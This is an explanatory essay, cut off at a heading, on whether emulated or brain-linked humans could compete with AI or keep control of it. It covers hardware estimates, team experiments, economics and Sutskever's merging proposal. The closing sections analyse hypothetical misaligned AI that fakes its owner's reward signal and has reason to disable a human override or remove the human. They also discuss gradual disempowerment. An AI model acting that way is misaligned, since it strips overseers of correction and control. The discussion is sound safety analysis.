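Many hardware estimates go back to two tables in the Sandberg and Bostrom report. The tables list 11 levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. At a 2007 workshop, most participants expected a successful emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. Level 4, a spiking network, tracks when each neuron fires and the state of each connection. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides every neuron into small compartments and also tracks the voltages and currents in each.

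| | Spiking network | Electrophysiology |
|---|---|---|
| What the computer stores | 10¹⁵ connections, 8 bytes each | 10¹⁶ variables, 1 byte each |
| Updates per second | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Operations per second | 10¹⁸ | 10²² |
| Memory | 8 petabytes | 10 petabytes |
| Memory traffic | 8 exabytes a second | 100 exabytes a second |

The last row is memory multiplied by updates per second, assuming the computer reads all of its memory at every update. (An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.) The operations figure for the spiking network looks like a mistake, because 10¹⁵ connections at 10 operations each, 1,000 times a second, comes to 10¹⁹ operations per second. The discrepancy is small compared with the difference between the two columns.

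The memo starts from Zanichelli and colleagues' newer reference model of intermediate detail, which has five compartments per neuron. Running it at normal speed needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations and 27 exabytes of memory traffic per second. The 472,000 chips of a gigawatt datacentre can together read about 3.8 exabytes a second from memory, so the entire datacentre would run this one person at about a seventh of normal speed.

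Nearly all of that traffic is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so more than 99.9% of the updates occur when no spike has arrived. If the software updated a synapse only when a spike arrived, by the memo's estimate it could run on 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, including an allowance for learning.

Memory then becomes the limit, because the computer must still hold 3 to 5 petabytes of data describing the synapses. The memo's estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. But at 80 gigabytes each, the data would fill 37,500 to 62,500 of them, so the estimate seems to rely on some compression. One person would need about 11,000 to 18,000 of the newer GB300 chips, which would draw 23 to 38 megawatts. Someone emulated in this much detail would fill a fair-sized datacentre but be no cleverer than before. A gigawatt site could hold 26 to 44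 such people.

The largest brain simulation so far, in 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of real-time speed. Simulations that need more biological detail could take far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a brain down to individual molecules would take 10⁴³ operations per second.

### The growth that needs no theory of the mind

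Suppose all of this works, and a person wakes up in a gigawatt datacentre with at least 96% of the chips idle. The simplest ways to use the spare chips are to run the emulation faster, run more copies of it, or give it more memory and tools, but none of these changes the kind of thought the person can have. Widening the mind itself would change that, but is much harder.

Engineers could finish emulating a human brain and still have no idea how to build a larger mind. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it an advantage of brain emulation that engineers need only a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds, without knowing how the parts produce intelligence. Similarly, someone who writes an emulator for an old games console can run a game at ten times its normal speed, save it at any moment and start a hundred copies, all without having seen the game's source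 code. But adding a third player to a two-player game takes somebody who understands the code.

Running the detailed model faster mostly means spreading the work over more chips. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and every chip must finish one step before any of them starts the next. In the memo's central case, each of 20,000 chips simulates 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds per step. A step can take up to 100 microseconds in real time, 20 at five times human speed, and 10 at ten times, which is too short. The memo therefore puts the limit at around five times human speed.

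That limit applies to a fixed number of chips. If the same neurons were spread across all 472,000 chips, each chip would need only about half a microsecond, and the main delay would come from messages between chips. The person might then think at a few tens of times human speed. At 30 times, a year's thinking would take 12 days, but it would still be the same sort of thinking. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight.

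Copying an emulation would be easier still. If it filled 18,000 chips and each chip could send 100 gigabytes a second across the site, a complete copy would take about three seconds. The site would run out of room between the 26th and 44th copy, so a thousand copies would need 23 to 38 such sites. On lower estimates of how much a brain stores, all thousand might fit in one site. Each copy could study a different subject, but no single copy would know them all.

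Engineers could also give the emulation a perfect record of everything it had seen, a vast library and a staff of AI assistants. It could use these through its simulated eyes and ears, as people already use computers. The person would still have to look things up, and even running at 30 times human speed, they would read only about 600 bits per second of outside time.

A library that worked like memory, so that the right fact came to mind unprompted, would be harder to build than one the person had to consult. Emulation would let engineers set any simulated synapse to any value without surgery, but they would not know which values to choose.

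### Widening the mind itself

A wider mind might hold 40 ideas at once, where an ordinary person manages about four, or follow several trains of thought together and notice how they connect. It might grasp a proof or an economy as a whole instead of piece by piece. Nobody knows which changes to a brain would have these effects. Zheng and Meister, for instance, could not explain why people seem limited to one train of thought, so an engineer trying to remove the limit would not know which circuit to enlarge.

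The most hopeful answer is that engineers could add more cortex. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains but have broadly similar cells and layout. Artificial networks also tend to get more capable as they get bigger, even when their designers cannot explain how they work. Perhaps a person's mind would also grow with added cortex, without anyone needing a theory of how it works.

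Engineers can even enlarge an artificial network without disturbing what it has learned. Suppose a neuron sends its signal onward with strength *w*. An engineer replaces it with two identical neurons, each with strength *w*/2. Their combined strength is *w*/2 + *w*/2 = *w*, so the network behaves exactly as before. Further training then makes the two neurons differ, and they take on different jobs.

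In an emulation, duplicating neurons in the same way would quickly use up a datacentre's memory. If every neuron becomes two, each old connection becomes four, because both copies of one neuron connect to both copies of the other. Two rounds of doubling would need 16 times the original memory, and a third would need 64 times, more than a gigawatt site could hold. A person emulated at this level of detail could therefore have only four times as many neurons before the site ran out of room for another doubling, unless the engineers pruned the extra connections.

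Training the enlarged brain is the harder problem. When developers train an artificial network, they score its answers and adjust the connections to raise the score, but there is no agreed score for being a wiser version of oneself. An emulated person would have to learn to use the new neurons in the ordinary way, under rules that evolution tuned for a brain of the usual size growing through childhood. Time might not be an obstacle, since 20 years of experience at 30 times human speed would take eight months. But living brains depend on a close balance between cells that excite their neighbours and cells that quieten them, and losing that balance can cause epilepsy. Doubling the neurons would preserve the balance at first, but nobody knows whether it would last as the person learned.

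Enthusiasts can reply that the understanding would come quickly once emulations existed. Engineers could save an emulation, try a change, test the result and restore the original, which no neurosurgeon can do. They could also record every neuron at once and repeat an experiment from an identical starting point. Sandberg and Bostrom call emulation an ideal test bed for neuroscience. These advantages are the best reason to think that widening might take years rather than centuries.

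But trial and error works best when failures show up quickly. A test could show within minutes whether a modified person solved puzzles faster, while changes in judgement, motives or sanity might take months to appear. The memo notes that small chemical changes already alter personality, and that making somebody much smarter is a far larger intervention. It predicts that the effects will be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI system, because engineers control an AI system's architecture. Modern AI systems are also hard to interpret, so the difference may be smaller than it sounds. Each failed experiment would also leave a damaged version of a person, and somebody would have to decide what to do with them.

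### Are a thousand copies one mind?

If widening proved too difficult, an emulated person could try to become a larger mind by coordinating a thousand copies of themselves. The copies would start with the same memories and aims, so they would presumably trust one another and need few explanations. But their experiences would differ by the end of the first day.

A thousand people who communicated by talking and writing would be an organisation rather than a single mind, even if they agreed about everything. Reading carries roughly a billionth as much information per second as the fibres joining the two halves of a brain might.

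Copies could share more than words, because each neuron in one copy has an exact counterpart in every other, unlike neurons in unrelated people. Engineers could record how each synapse changed in each copy during the day, combine the changes and apply them to every copy overnight. If a thousand copies had each learned something different, averaging the changes would leave each lesson at a thousandth of its original strength. Adding them would preserve lessons that used separate synapses but might ruin the synapses that several lessons shared. Users of image generators combine a few adjustments in roughly this way, as Jiang described, but nobody has tried it with a thousand adjustments or with an emulated brain.

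Even if it worked, the copies would start each morning with the same memories but think separately during the day. To act as one mind, they would need continuous links, so that what one noticed could change what the others thought a moment later. A datacentre's network could carry the signals, but arranging a thousand brains so that those signals formed one train of thought would require the same knowledge as widening a single brain, and we don't yet have it.

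An organisation of copies would be good enough for many purposes. Companies build aircraft that no employee could design alone. But the copies would do less well on a problem that one mind had to hold all at once, and they would share the original person's blind spots.

### Who would do the engineering?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Schons tentatively guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will come in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, and that a human one will come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. The human emulation could come another 20 to 50 years later. These dates depend on first emulating a much smaller brain, and they don't include any time for enlarging the emulated mind.

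Shulman expects advanced AI to develop brain emulation quickly, and thinks emulation is a relatively promising project to attempt with early AGI. If people try to develop it before AGI, AI developers may be the first to benefit from partial discoveries, a risk Yudkowsky and Soares also saw in interface research.

Some of the work would be slow however clever the AI was. The memo allows 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons behave, partly because each batch of lab-grown neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature. It allows another 2 to 4 months for tests on mice and 2 to 4 for the human scan. These stages mostly have to happen in order, so they would take 7 to 20 months in total, and longer if a test failed. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived at the end of 2027, the first emulated person might follow between mid-2028 and late 2029. AI would by then have been ahead for a year or two, when each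 month of progress could matter a great deal.

Without advanced AI to help, a human emulation is probably decades away. A long halt on general AI might leave enough time if governments still allowed narrower systems, such as the ones that trace neurons, but researchers would have to discover the learning rules largely by themselves.

An emulated person could take over some of the engineering. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* assumes that an emulation may modify itself, and warns of the power that "fast, self-modified cognition" would bring. An emulated neuroscientist running at 30 times human speed could do 30 years of work on the widening problem in one year. The AI that had made the emulation possible could also work on that problem, and on improving itself.

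## Could an upgraded person compete with AI that has no human part?

An upgraded person would compete with AI that runs on the same chips but has no brain to connect to, copy or keep alive. Several of the people who have thought longest about merging with AI, including some who still want to do it, expect AI with no human part to win.

### The brain's shrinking share

In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking recommended genetic engineering and direct links between brains and computers to help people keep up with machines. The links were meant to make artificial brains add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, dismissed the genetic plan as absurdly slow but agreed about the links, which he had recommended for years. He expected the links to let people keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle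 of this century. He estimated that electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the connections between neurons. He also cited Moravec's expectation that a hybrid would end up 99.999…% nonbiological, which would make the living part "pretty trivial".

A single modern datacentre is enough to pass that figure. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a gigawatt site has the computing power of 2.4 million human brains. If a person connected to all of it, the hardware would supply 99.99996% of the hybrid's computing power.

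Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, concluded in 2005 that merging with AI was pointless. According to a summary of his argument quoted in a comment under niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), the biological component would be insignificant next to the electronic one, so the resulting mind would barely differ from an AI with no brain in it.

But the brain could matter a lot even if it did only a small share of the computing, just as a good chief executive can be worth the salary while doing a tiny fraction of a company's work. Whether a small human part could steer the whole is a separate question. To show that hybrids would lose, critics also have to show that the brain holds the hardware back.

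Shulman expects enhancement to let people keep up for only "a few weeks or months". He thinks the bottleneck is the speed of human thought rather than the connection to the AI, because an AI that was trying to help would understand its user perfectly well through speech. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon objected more bluntly in June 2026 that "the substrate is wrong", referring to the living tissue that a human mind runs on.

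Yudkowsky and Soares, who compared augmented people to cyborg horses racing the Model T, say the horse's builders would lose even with a head start of two to 20 years. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine someone who can download experiences and control ten computers at once by thought, and ask what good this would do against an AI that did the same things 10,000 times faster while controlling a million computers.

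### The cost of waiting for a human

Suppose a job would take an unaided person 1,000 hours, about half a working year, and an AI works 1,000 times faster. The AI finishes in one hour. Now suppose a hybrid has to pass 5% of the job through the living brain at its usual speed. That part takes 50 hours. The hardware does the rest in 57 minutes, so the whole job takes about 51 hours. The hybrid is roughly 20 times as fast as the unaided person but takes about 51 times as long as the pure AI.

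The general formula is:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)*

Here *h* is the share of the work that needs the brain, and *s* is how many times faster the hardware is. This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out when adding processors stops helping. If *h* is 5%, the speed-up can never exceed 20-fold, however fast the hardware gets. If AI doubled in speed, the pure AI would finish in half the time, while the hybrid would save less than half an hour out of 51 hours.

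| Share that needs the brain | Time in the brain | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 hours | 500 hours | 2 |
| 20% | 200 hours | 201 hours | 5 |
| 5% | 50 hours | 51 hours | 20 |
| 1% | 10 hours | 11 hours | 91 |
| 0.1% | 1 hour | 2 hours | 500 |
| 0.01% | 6 minutes | 1 hour 6 minutes | 909 |
| None (pure AI) | none | 1 hour | 1,000 |

So the hybrid can nearly match pure AI, but only if the brain does almost none of the work. In the second-to-last row, the person contributes six minutes to half a year's work. A competitor using only AI could save those six minutes and wouldn't need to keep a person healthy, connected and willing to help.

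niplav describes when the trouble starts. While the AI is worse than people at most of the task, the AI limits what the pair can do. Once it is better, the human becomes the limit. Slow thinking is one reason, and another is that the AI's ideas may become so alien that somebody has to translate them into human concepts before the person can contribute anything.

Improving the brain would help, but each improvement would give only a one-time gain. A brain that thought twice as fast would cut the hybrid's time from 51 hours to 26. niplav points out that a twofold advantage disappears once AI doubles in speed or intelligence. If AI's speed doubled every seven months, as the record for computing capacity at one site has, a twofold upgrade would last seven months and a tenfold one just under two years. These figures are only slightly more generous than Shulman's estimate.

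A company could also employ 51 hybrids on separate jobs, and together they would produce as much as one pure AI. But each job would still take 51 hours, and the company would have to pay 51 people.

The better reply is that the calculation counts only time. Fifty hours of human thought might stop the hardware from solving the wrong problem. How much this helps depends on whether the AI can recognise success. If it can, it can keep trying until it succeeds. When each attempt takes an hour, it finishes sooner than the hybrid on average if more than one attempt in 51 (about 2%) works. If only a person can judge the result, as with a novel that is supposed to move people, extra attempts just give the judge more to review, and the human part may well be worth waiting for.

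A more radical reply is that the hardware is part of the person, so it never has to wait for them. niplav quotes the writer Tim Urban, who came round to this view while working on a long essay about Neuralink. Urban wrote that when the AI found an answer, its owner would think "Aha! I got it" rather than credit the AI. On this view, a hybrid that rarely uses its original brain is still the same person, thinking very fast.

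Whether or not that is right about identity, the hybrid could at best match a pure AI, since it would perform like one with a mostly idle brain attached. Engineers could instead build the extra hardware on the same plan as the cortex, which might keep the whole mind recognisably human, but then they couldn't use whatever design worked best. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised a darker possibility, also quoted under niplav's essay. People might hand over their skills to modules that have no experiences and that change their owners' values, and they could outcompete those who refused.

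### How human-computer teams lost their lead in chess

A 2017 article in The Conversation predicted that people might be useful in brain-machine systems at first, but that there would be less and less reason to include them as the machines improved. Something similar had already happened in chess.

In the early 2000s, organisers began holding "freestyle" chess tournaments, where players could consult computers during the game. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won one in 2005. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* credits their method of knowing what to ask the machines and when to overrule them. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion who had pioneered the format, concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer playing alone. People called such a team a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of myth.

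*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a 2013 chess program, Stockfish 4, to grade games from eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, and compared them with an equal number of performances by computers playing alone in the same years. Even then, when the advantage of human-computer teams was at its height, it depended on the measure used. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best, but they did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the average size of their mistakes.

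The human in a "centaur" chess team also had a narrow role. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had promoted human-machine teams as a model for future work, explained in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) that the person mostly chose which program to believe when two disagreed. Programs later became so strong that this stopped being worthwhile. Choosing between programs became useful again when ones with quite different styles appeared, but a program then did the choosing. Researchers combined up to ten versions of the chess system AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and the group played better than AlphaZero alone.

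The pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks anyone should have predicted this. In *Gwern about centaurs*, a forum comment, Gwern estimates that the era of centaurs, or human-computer teams, lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in the board game Go, after which the human was a "net liability".

Chess is unusually easy for a machine to practise because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it may be a poor guide to other fields. The forum post *Cyborg Periods* divides the history of each field into a human period, a "cyborg period" when teams of humans and AI do best, and an AI period when people add nothing or get in the way. Chess and Go are in the AI period. When the post appeared, it placed visual art, programming and trading in the cyborg period. It says some fields may never leave that period, while others could pass through it very quickly or skip it.

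### What experiments on teams have found

Experiments on other tasks are easy to misread because "AI helps people" and "people help AI" are different claims. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines augmentation as a person with AI doing better than the person alone, and synergy as the pair doing better than either alone. A hybrid would need synergy to beat pure AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, human-AI pairs outperformed unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The result depended on which partner was stronger, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out. Pairs outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54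 when the AI was stronger.

In one judgement task, people alone got 55% of answers right, the AI alone got 73%, and the two together got 69%. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) attributes the four-point drop from the AI's score to poorly calibrated trust. The participants were bad at deciding when to overrule the AI.

People tend to trust AI at the wrong times. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with about 80% accuracy. When they saw wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, their accuracy fell to between 20% and 45%, and experience only partly protected them. In another experiment, recruiters given a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. Yet people also discount AI advice when it is right.

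The same three researchers have since had AI agents repeat their analysis on newer studies, all of generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and finds almost the same pattern. Pairs beat unaided people by 0.53 and trail the better partner working alone by 0.35. The 0.35 gap is wider than the one found in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so this isn't evidence that teamwork is getting worse. The gap is also less certain than the 0.53 gain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Pairs did better when each partner handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

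*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is more encouraging. Its participants improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, even if the AI was weaker than the typical participant. They improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they must have been doing more than copying its answers. Skill at working with AI was only moderately related to skill at solving problems alone, and some of the best solo performers were no longer among the best when they worked with AI. But the gains are measured against people working alone, so they count as augmentation in the stricter vocabulary. In a second set of data, where the AI gave one-way advice instead of holding a conversation, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong.

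None of these participants had a brain implant. An implant might deliver the AI's suggestion faster, but the person would still have to judge whether to accept it, and most of the loss seems to occur at that step. Adding a person has also made results worse on tasks where the AI alone was better than the person, and there are more such tasks as AI improves.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

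Advocates of teamwork have a much bigger example than any of these experiments. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that four separate machine checks finished the next day without errors.

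By Alpöge's account, both he and Claude made real contributions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of this account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The timeline covers the 41 days after 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result. Alpöge had seen how two quite different ideas came together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the work towards a setting where they might combine again. Claude then took over more and more of the mathematics, some of it in an area that Alpöge says he has not mastered, and he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says one of Claude's suggestions, about how many times to repeat a certain construction, would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

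His largest contribution may have been deciding to try. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035. Claude, when asked, put the odds of such an effort working within 40 days at 0.05%. An AI that chose its projects by its own forecasts would presumably not have tried.

On the other hand, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in mathematics. Nobody has run the same model on the same problem without Alpöge, so nobody knows how much difference he made. Soundar and alkjash (2026), in *Cyborg Takeover*, argue that people who work very closely with AI will probably reach dangerous levels of capability before AI does by itself.

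The proof fits the bottleneck calculation quite well. Alpöge's guidance mattered most near the beginning, and no human had to check the result. A person reading one line a second, without sleeping, would need about 197 days to finish it. People are still working out what the completed proof says. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and did not yet include a proof of the central inequality.

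It is also a success for working with AI rather than merging with it. Alpöge didn't need an implant, and he doesn't suggest in his account that a faster connection to Claude would have helped.

### Emulated people against engineered AI

An emulation doesn't have to wait for a living brain, which removes the worst of the bottleneck. Suppose an emulated person does the human 5% of the 1,000-hour job at 30 times human speed, which might be possible with a whole gigawatt datacentre. Those 50 hours shrink to an hour and 40 minutes, and with the rest of the work running on other hardware, the job takes about 2.6 hours. The pure AI takes one hour, so the emulation is 2.6 times slower, compared with 51 times slower for a person with a living brain. Shulman also thinks emulation is probably far more potent than any brain-computer interface.

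The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is a detailed study of an economy that runs on emulated workers. An employer could train one excellent engineer, make as many copies as there was work for, and run them faster or slower as demand changed. But the scenario depends on emulations being more capable or cheaper than any other AI at the time.

Around 2000, it was reasonable to expect uploaded human minds to arrive before comparable AI. In the 2026 essay *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin recalls that engineered intelligence then seemed to need several conceptual breakthroughs, while brain mapping at least offered a route, from worm to fly to fish to mouse to human. But developers built capable AI first by training on data, using methods much like those of 2000 on a far larger scale. AI now does many of the jobs that fiction gave to uploads, such as translating languages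 and writing reports, while scientists are still working on the fly brain.

Belkin doubts that there will ever be economic demand for simulated human brains. They carry "legacy code" from a long evolutionary struggle to survive, and they were not selected to be especially good at modern office work. He compares using a simulated brain to write software with employing people to do long division.

The running costs support his view. A detailed emulation of one person would draw 23 to 38 megawatts at normal speed. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, each hour of thought would cost $1,600 to $2,700 in electricity, excluding the chips. A gigawatt site might instead run 30,000 to 300,000 brain-equivalents, given its memory limits, with electricity for each costing between 23 cents and $2.30 an hour. To compete, the emulated engineer would therefore have to be hundreds or thousands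 of times as productive as an AI that used one brain-equivalent.

Emulations would get cheaper as researchers discovered which biological details they could leave out. But pure AI would also benefit from cheaper chips, and the emulation would face the same dilemma as the hybrid, because every part that engineers replaced with something more efficient would make it less like a human brain. Moravec, an enthusiast for uploading, accepted that human minds had evolved for a world very unlike the inside of a computer. He thought they would have to become very different from human to stay competitive there. Yudkowsky has compared upgrading a human mind to upgrading a living bird until it can carry passengers, while keeping it healthy throughout. He thinks it would be much easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747.

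Defenders of emulation can argue that the brain may contain some valuable trick that AI developers haven't found. If so, once scientists had recorded a working emulation in enough detail to find the trick, developers could copy it into a pure AI and leave out human traits the AI didn't need, such as personal memories, fears and the need for sleep.

Hanson's economy would make more sense if governments banned other advanced AI but allowed emulation. Emulations might also exist for reasons other than labour, such as letting someone go on living after their body failed. Belkin's argument doesn't cover that case, because it is about what employers would pay for. A person emulated for this reason would be a customer rather than a worker, though they would still need a way to pay for the electricity.

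### Earning a living without winning

People who can't match AI's output might still keep their standing. Economists often point to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can design 1,000 machine parts or write 100 letters in an hour, and a person can design one part or write one letter. The AI gives up ten parts for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only one. Both therefore gain if the AI designs only parts and buys its letters from the person for, say, five parts each.

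The principle guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that the person can live on the proceeds. The example also works only while the AI's hours are scarce. If the owner can start another copy of the AI for 50 cents an hour, and that copy writes 100 letters an hour, each letter costs half a cent. The person, who writes one letter an hour, can then earn no more than half a cent an hour.

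Something like this happened to horses after the internal combustion engine arrived. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all of Britain's working horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. By 1924 fewer than two million remained.

A datacentre-scale mind would have a further problem, because its hardware would be valuable to others. If pure AI earned twice as much from the same chips, an enlarged person who rented them would be outbid. One who owned them could keep using them, but would give up half the income the chips could bring in by running AI instead.

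Owning hardware may therefore protect a person's standing better than becoming part of it. Someone with a share in a datacentre can live on the rent without an implant, just as a landlord doesn't have to be good at the tenant's job. This depends on having property and on the law continuing to protect it. Even then, property rights might not be enough, because a much cleverer AI could persuade its owner to accept a long series of bad but legal bargains.

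Another source of income is work that customers want a human to do. Chess players still have audiences decades after a computer beat the world champion, because spectators are interested in people. But this preference favours ordinary people over upgraded ones. A player with a chess engine in their head would be cheating, and a patient who wants a human at the bedside may not regard a datacentre-scale mind as human.

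Finally, governments could hold back pure AI. A researcher who posts as vie resigned from OpenAI in December 2026 to work on what vie calls coevolution. In posts quoted in *Coevolution* (Huffman, 2026), vie expects AI on its present course to end up keeping humans more or less as zoo animals. The researcher argues that developers should slow down and that people should use neurotechnology to make themselves smarter before they decide whether to let AI improve itself. Huffman is interested but sceptical about the details.

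Others support brain-computer interfaces because they don't believe anyone can slow AI down. The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy argued on The Jim Rutt Show (*Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*) that a slowdown fails if even one participant defects, since the defector could then dominate everyone else. He would rather speed up the development of the interfaces, so that at least some of the next century's minds have human origins.

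A law could close the gap without stopping AI altogether by requiring a person to make certain decisions in every important project. Every law-abiding competitor would then be a hybrid, so none would lose business to the others by keeping a human involved. At a human share of 5%, though, a company that secretly broke the law would finish in one hour what its rivals did in 51. If AI became ten times faster, that company would be about 500 times as fast as its rivals. The reward for cheating would keep growing as AI improved, so enforcement would have to improve too.

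## Would merging keep people in control of AI?

A law can require a person to be in charge of each important project without giving that person any real influence. If the AI does all the investigating and the person can't follow its reasoning, their approval becomes a formality. Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, thinks this could eventually happen to everybody, even if AI stays obedient. His remedy is for people to merge with AI, though he doesn't like the idea.

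### Sutskever's argument

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that things could go well "at least for quite some time" if the first very powerful AI systems cared about all beings that can feel. Governments might pay everyone a high income, he said, but he doubted this arrangement would last, because political systems eventually stop working.

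One way to protect people through those changes would be to give each person an AI that follows their orders. The AI would earn money for its owner, argue for the owner's interests in politics, and write a short report on what it had done. The owner would reply, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever objected that the owner is then "no longer a participant", and called this a precarious place to be. The owner could still give a different order, but would have no independent idea of what to order.

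His solution is for people to become part AI, through what he called "Neuralink++". The AI's understanding would pass to the person "wholesale", so the person would be fully involved in each situation instead of reading about it afterwards. He introduced the idea by saying, "I don't like this solution, but it is a solution".

Others share this worry. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes "gradual disempowerment", a term from a paper that the researcher Jan Kulveit co-wrote. Kulveit argues that people could lose their influence without any AI plotting to take it, because AI is useful enough that companies and governments have good reasons to keep handing work over to it. *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, proposes the same remedy as Sutskever with much more enthusiasm. Pugnet expects external constraints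 on AI to hold for a few years, and thinks that only "alignment-by-integration", which couples human values directly to the machine, will last.

Sutskever acknowledged that his argument assumes the first powerful systems already care about people, so merging is his plan for after alignment has succeeded. Patel doubted that caring about sentient life would be enough, because there might one day be trillions of AIs, and humans would be a tiny fraction of all sentient beings. Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best aim.

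The argument also works only if an interface could write understanding into a brain, which nobody knows how to do, and if the brain would have room for it. Suppose an AI thinks 1,000 times as fast as its owner and never stops. Each day it does 24,000 hours' worth of human thinking, while the owner is awake for 16 hours. The owner can follow at most one hour in every 1,500, and something has to choose which one. If the AI chooses, the owner still gets only the AI's report of its thinking, though a much more vivid one.

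People could understand an AI perfectly and still not control it. An airline pilot flying as a passenger may understand everything the crew does but have no say in where the plane lands. Merging would keep people in control only if their wishes influenced what the joint system did.

### Could the human part supply the motives?

*We have to Upgrade* suggests that this force might come from people becoming "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a small, old structure deep in the brain that is involved in fear and other emotions, and the new cortex is the AI. The human part would do little of the thinking but would decide its purpose. Strad, a technology worker who posted about merging on the Effective Altruism Forum, hopes that making an AI part of us would tie its motives to ours more firmly than programmers could. Strad also asks whether being connected to a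 superintelligence would give anyone full control of it.

Patel put a similar idea to Sutskever, wondering whether the brain was an example of successful alignment. In Patel's account, the brainstem, at the base of the brain, directs a person to find a successful mate but can't work out what success means in a modern society. The cortex, which can work this out, still pursues the directive. If this is right, something simple can direct something far cleverer without understanding it.

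There is some evidence that the cortex needs direction of this kind. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions are useful partly because they are simple, which lets them work in many situations. They also go wrong, as hunger does when food is plentiful.

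Engineers can't copy the arrangement, because nobody knows how it works. Sutskever finds it easy to imagine how genes could make people want food that smells good, by connecting the cells that detect certain chemicals to the cells that signal reward. But no sensor detects social standing. The brain has to infer it from many clues, and evolution somehow made people care about the result. He considered whether genes mark a location in the brain and make people care about whatever happens there, but rejected the idea because people who lose half of their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

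The cortex may serve the older brain regions partly because it never has an alternative. It grows from the same genes as those regions and can't survive without them, and they influence what it learns from the first days of life. An AI attached to an adult brain would already have whatever aims its training had given it, and it could run without the brain. Musk has described AI as a third layer on top of the emotional brain and the cortex, a comparison niplav calls "leaky". An unaligned AI would be a more intelligent optimiser with different goals from the person's, and the cortex doesn't have that relationship to the emotional brain.

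Control within the brain is also incomplete. For example, contraception lets people satisfy their sex drive without reproducing, even though the drive evolved for reproduction. Similarly, an AI that worked to satisfy a signal from its owner's brain might learn to produce the signal without producing what the owner wanted.

niplav's survey of the arguments for and against interfaces goes through several ways of wiring a person's wishes into an AI. In one, the AI shows the person possible outcomes, the interface reads how much the person likes each, and the AI pursues the favourites. It would be quicker to read the person's ultimate goals straight from the brain, but niplav doubts that the brain stores them separately from plans and habits. In another design, the human does all the long-term planning and the AI handles only the next few steps. That might stop the AI from forming dangerous long-term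 plans, at the price of making it wait for the human.

The most direct design lets the person override the AI's decisions at any moment. But if the AI is pursuing a goal as hard as it can, the override is an obstacle, so the AI has a reason to disable it or get rid of the human. niplav concludes that merging helps only when the AI is already aligned or doesn't pursue a goal so single-mindedly.

### Letting an AI into the brain

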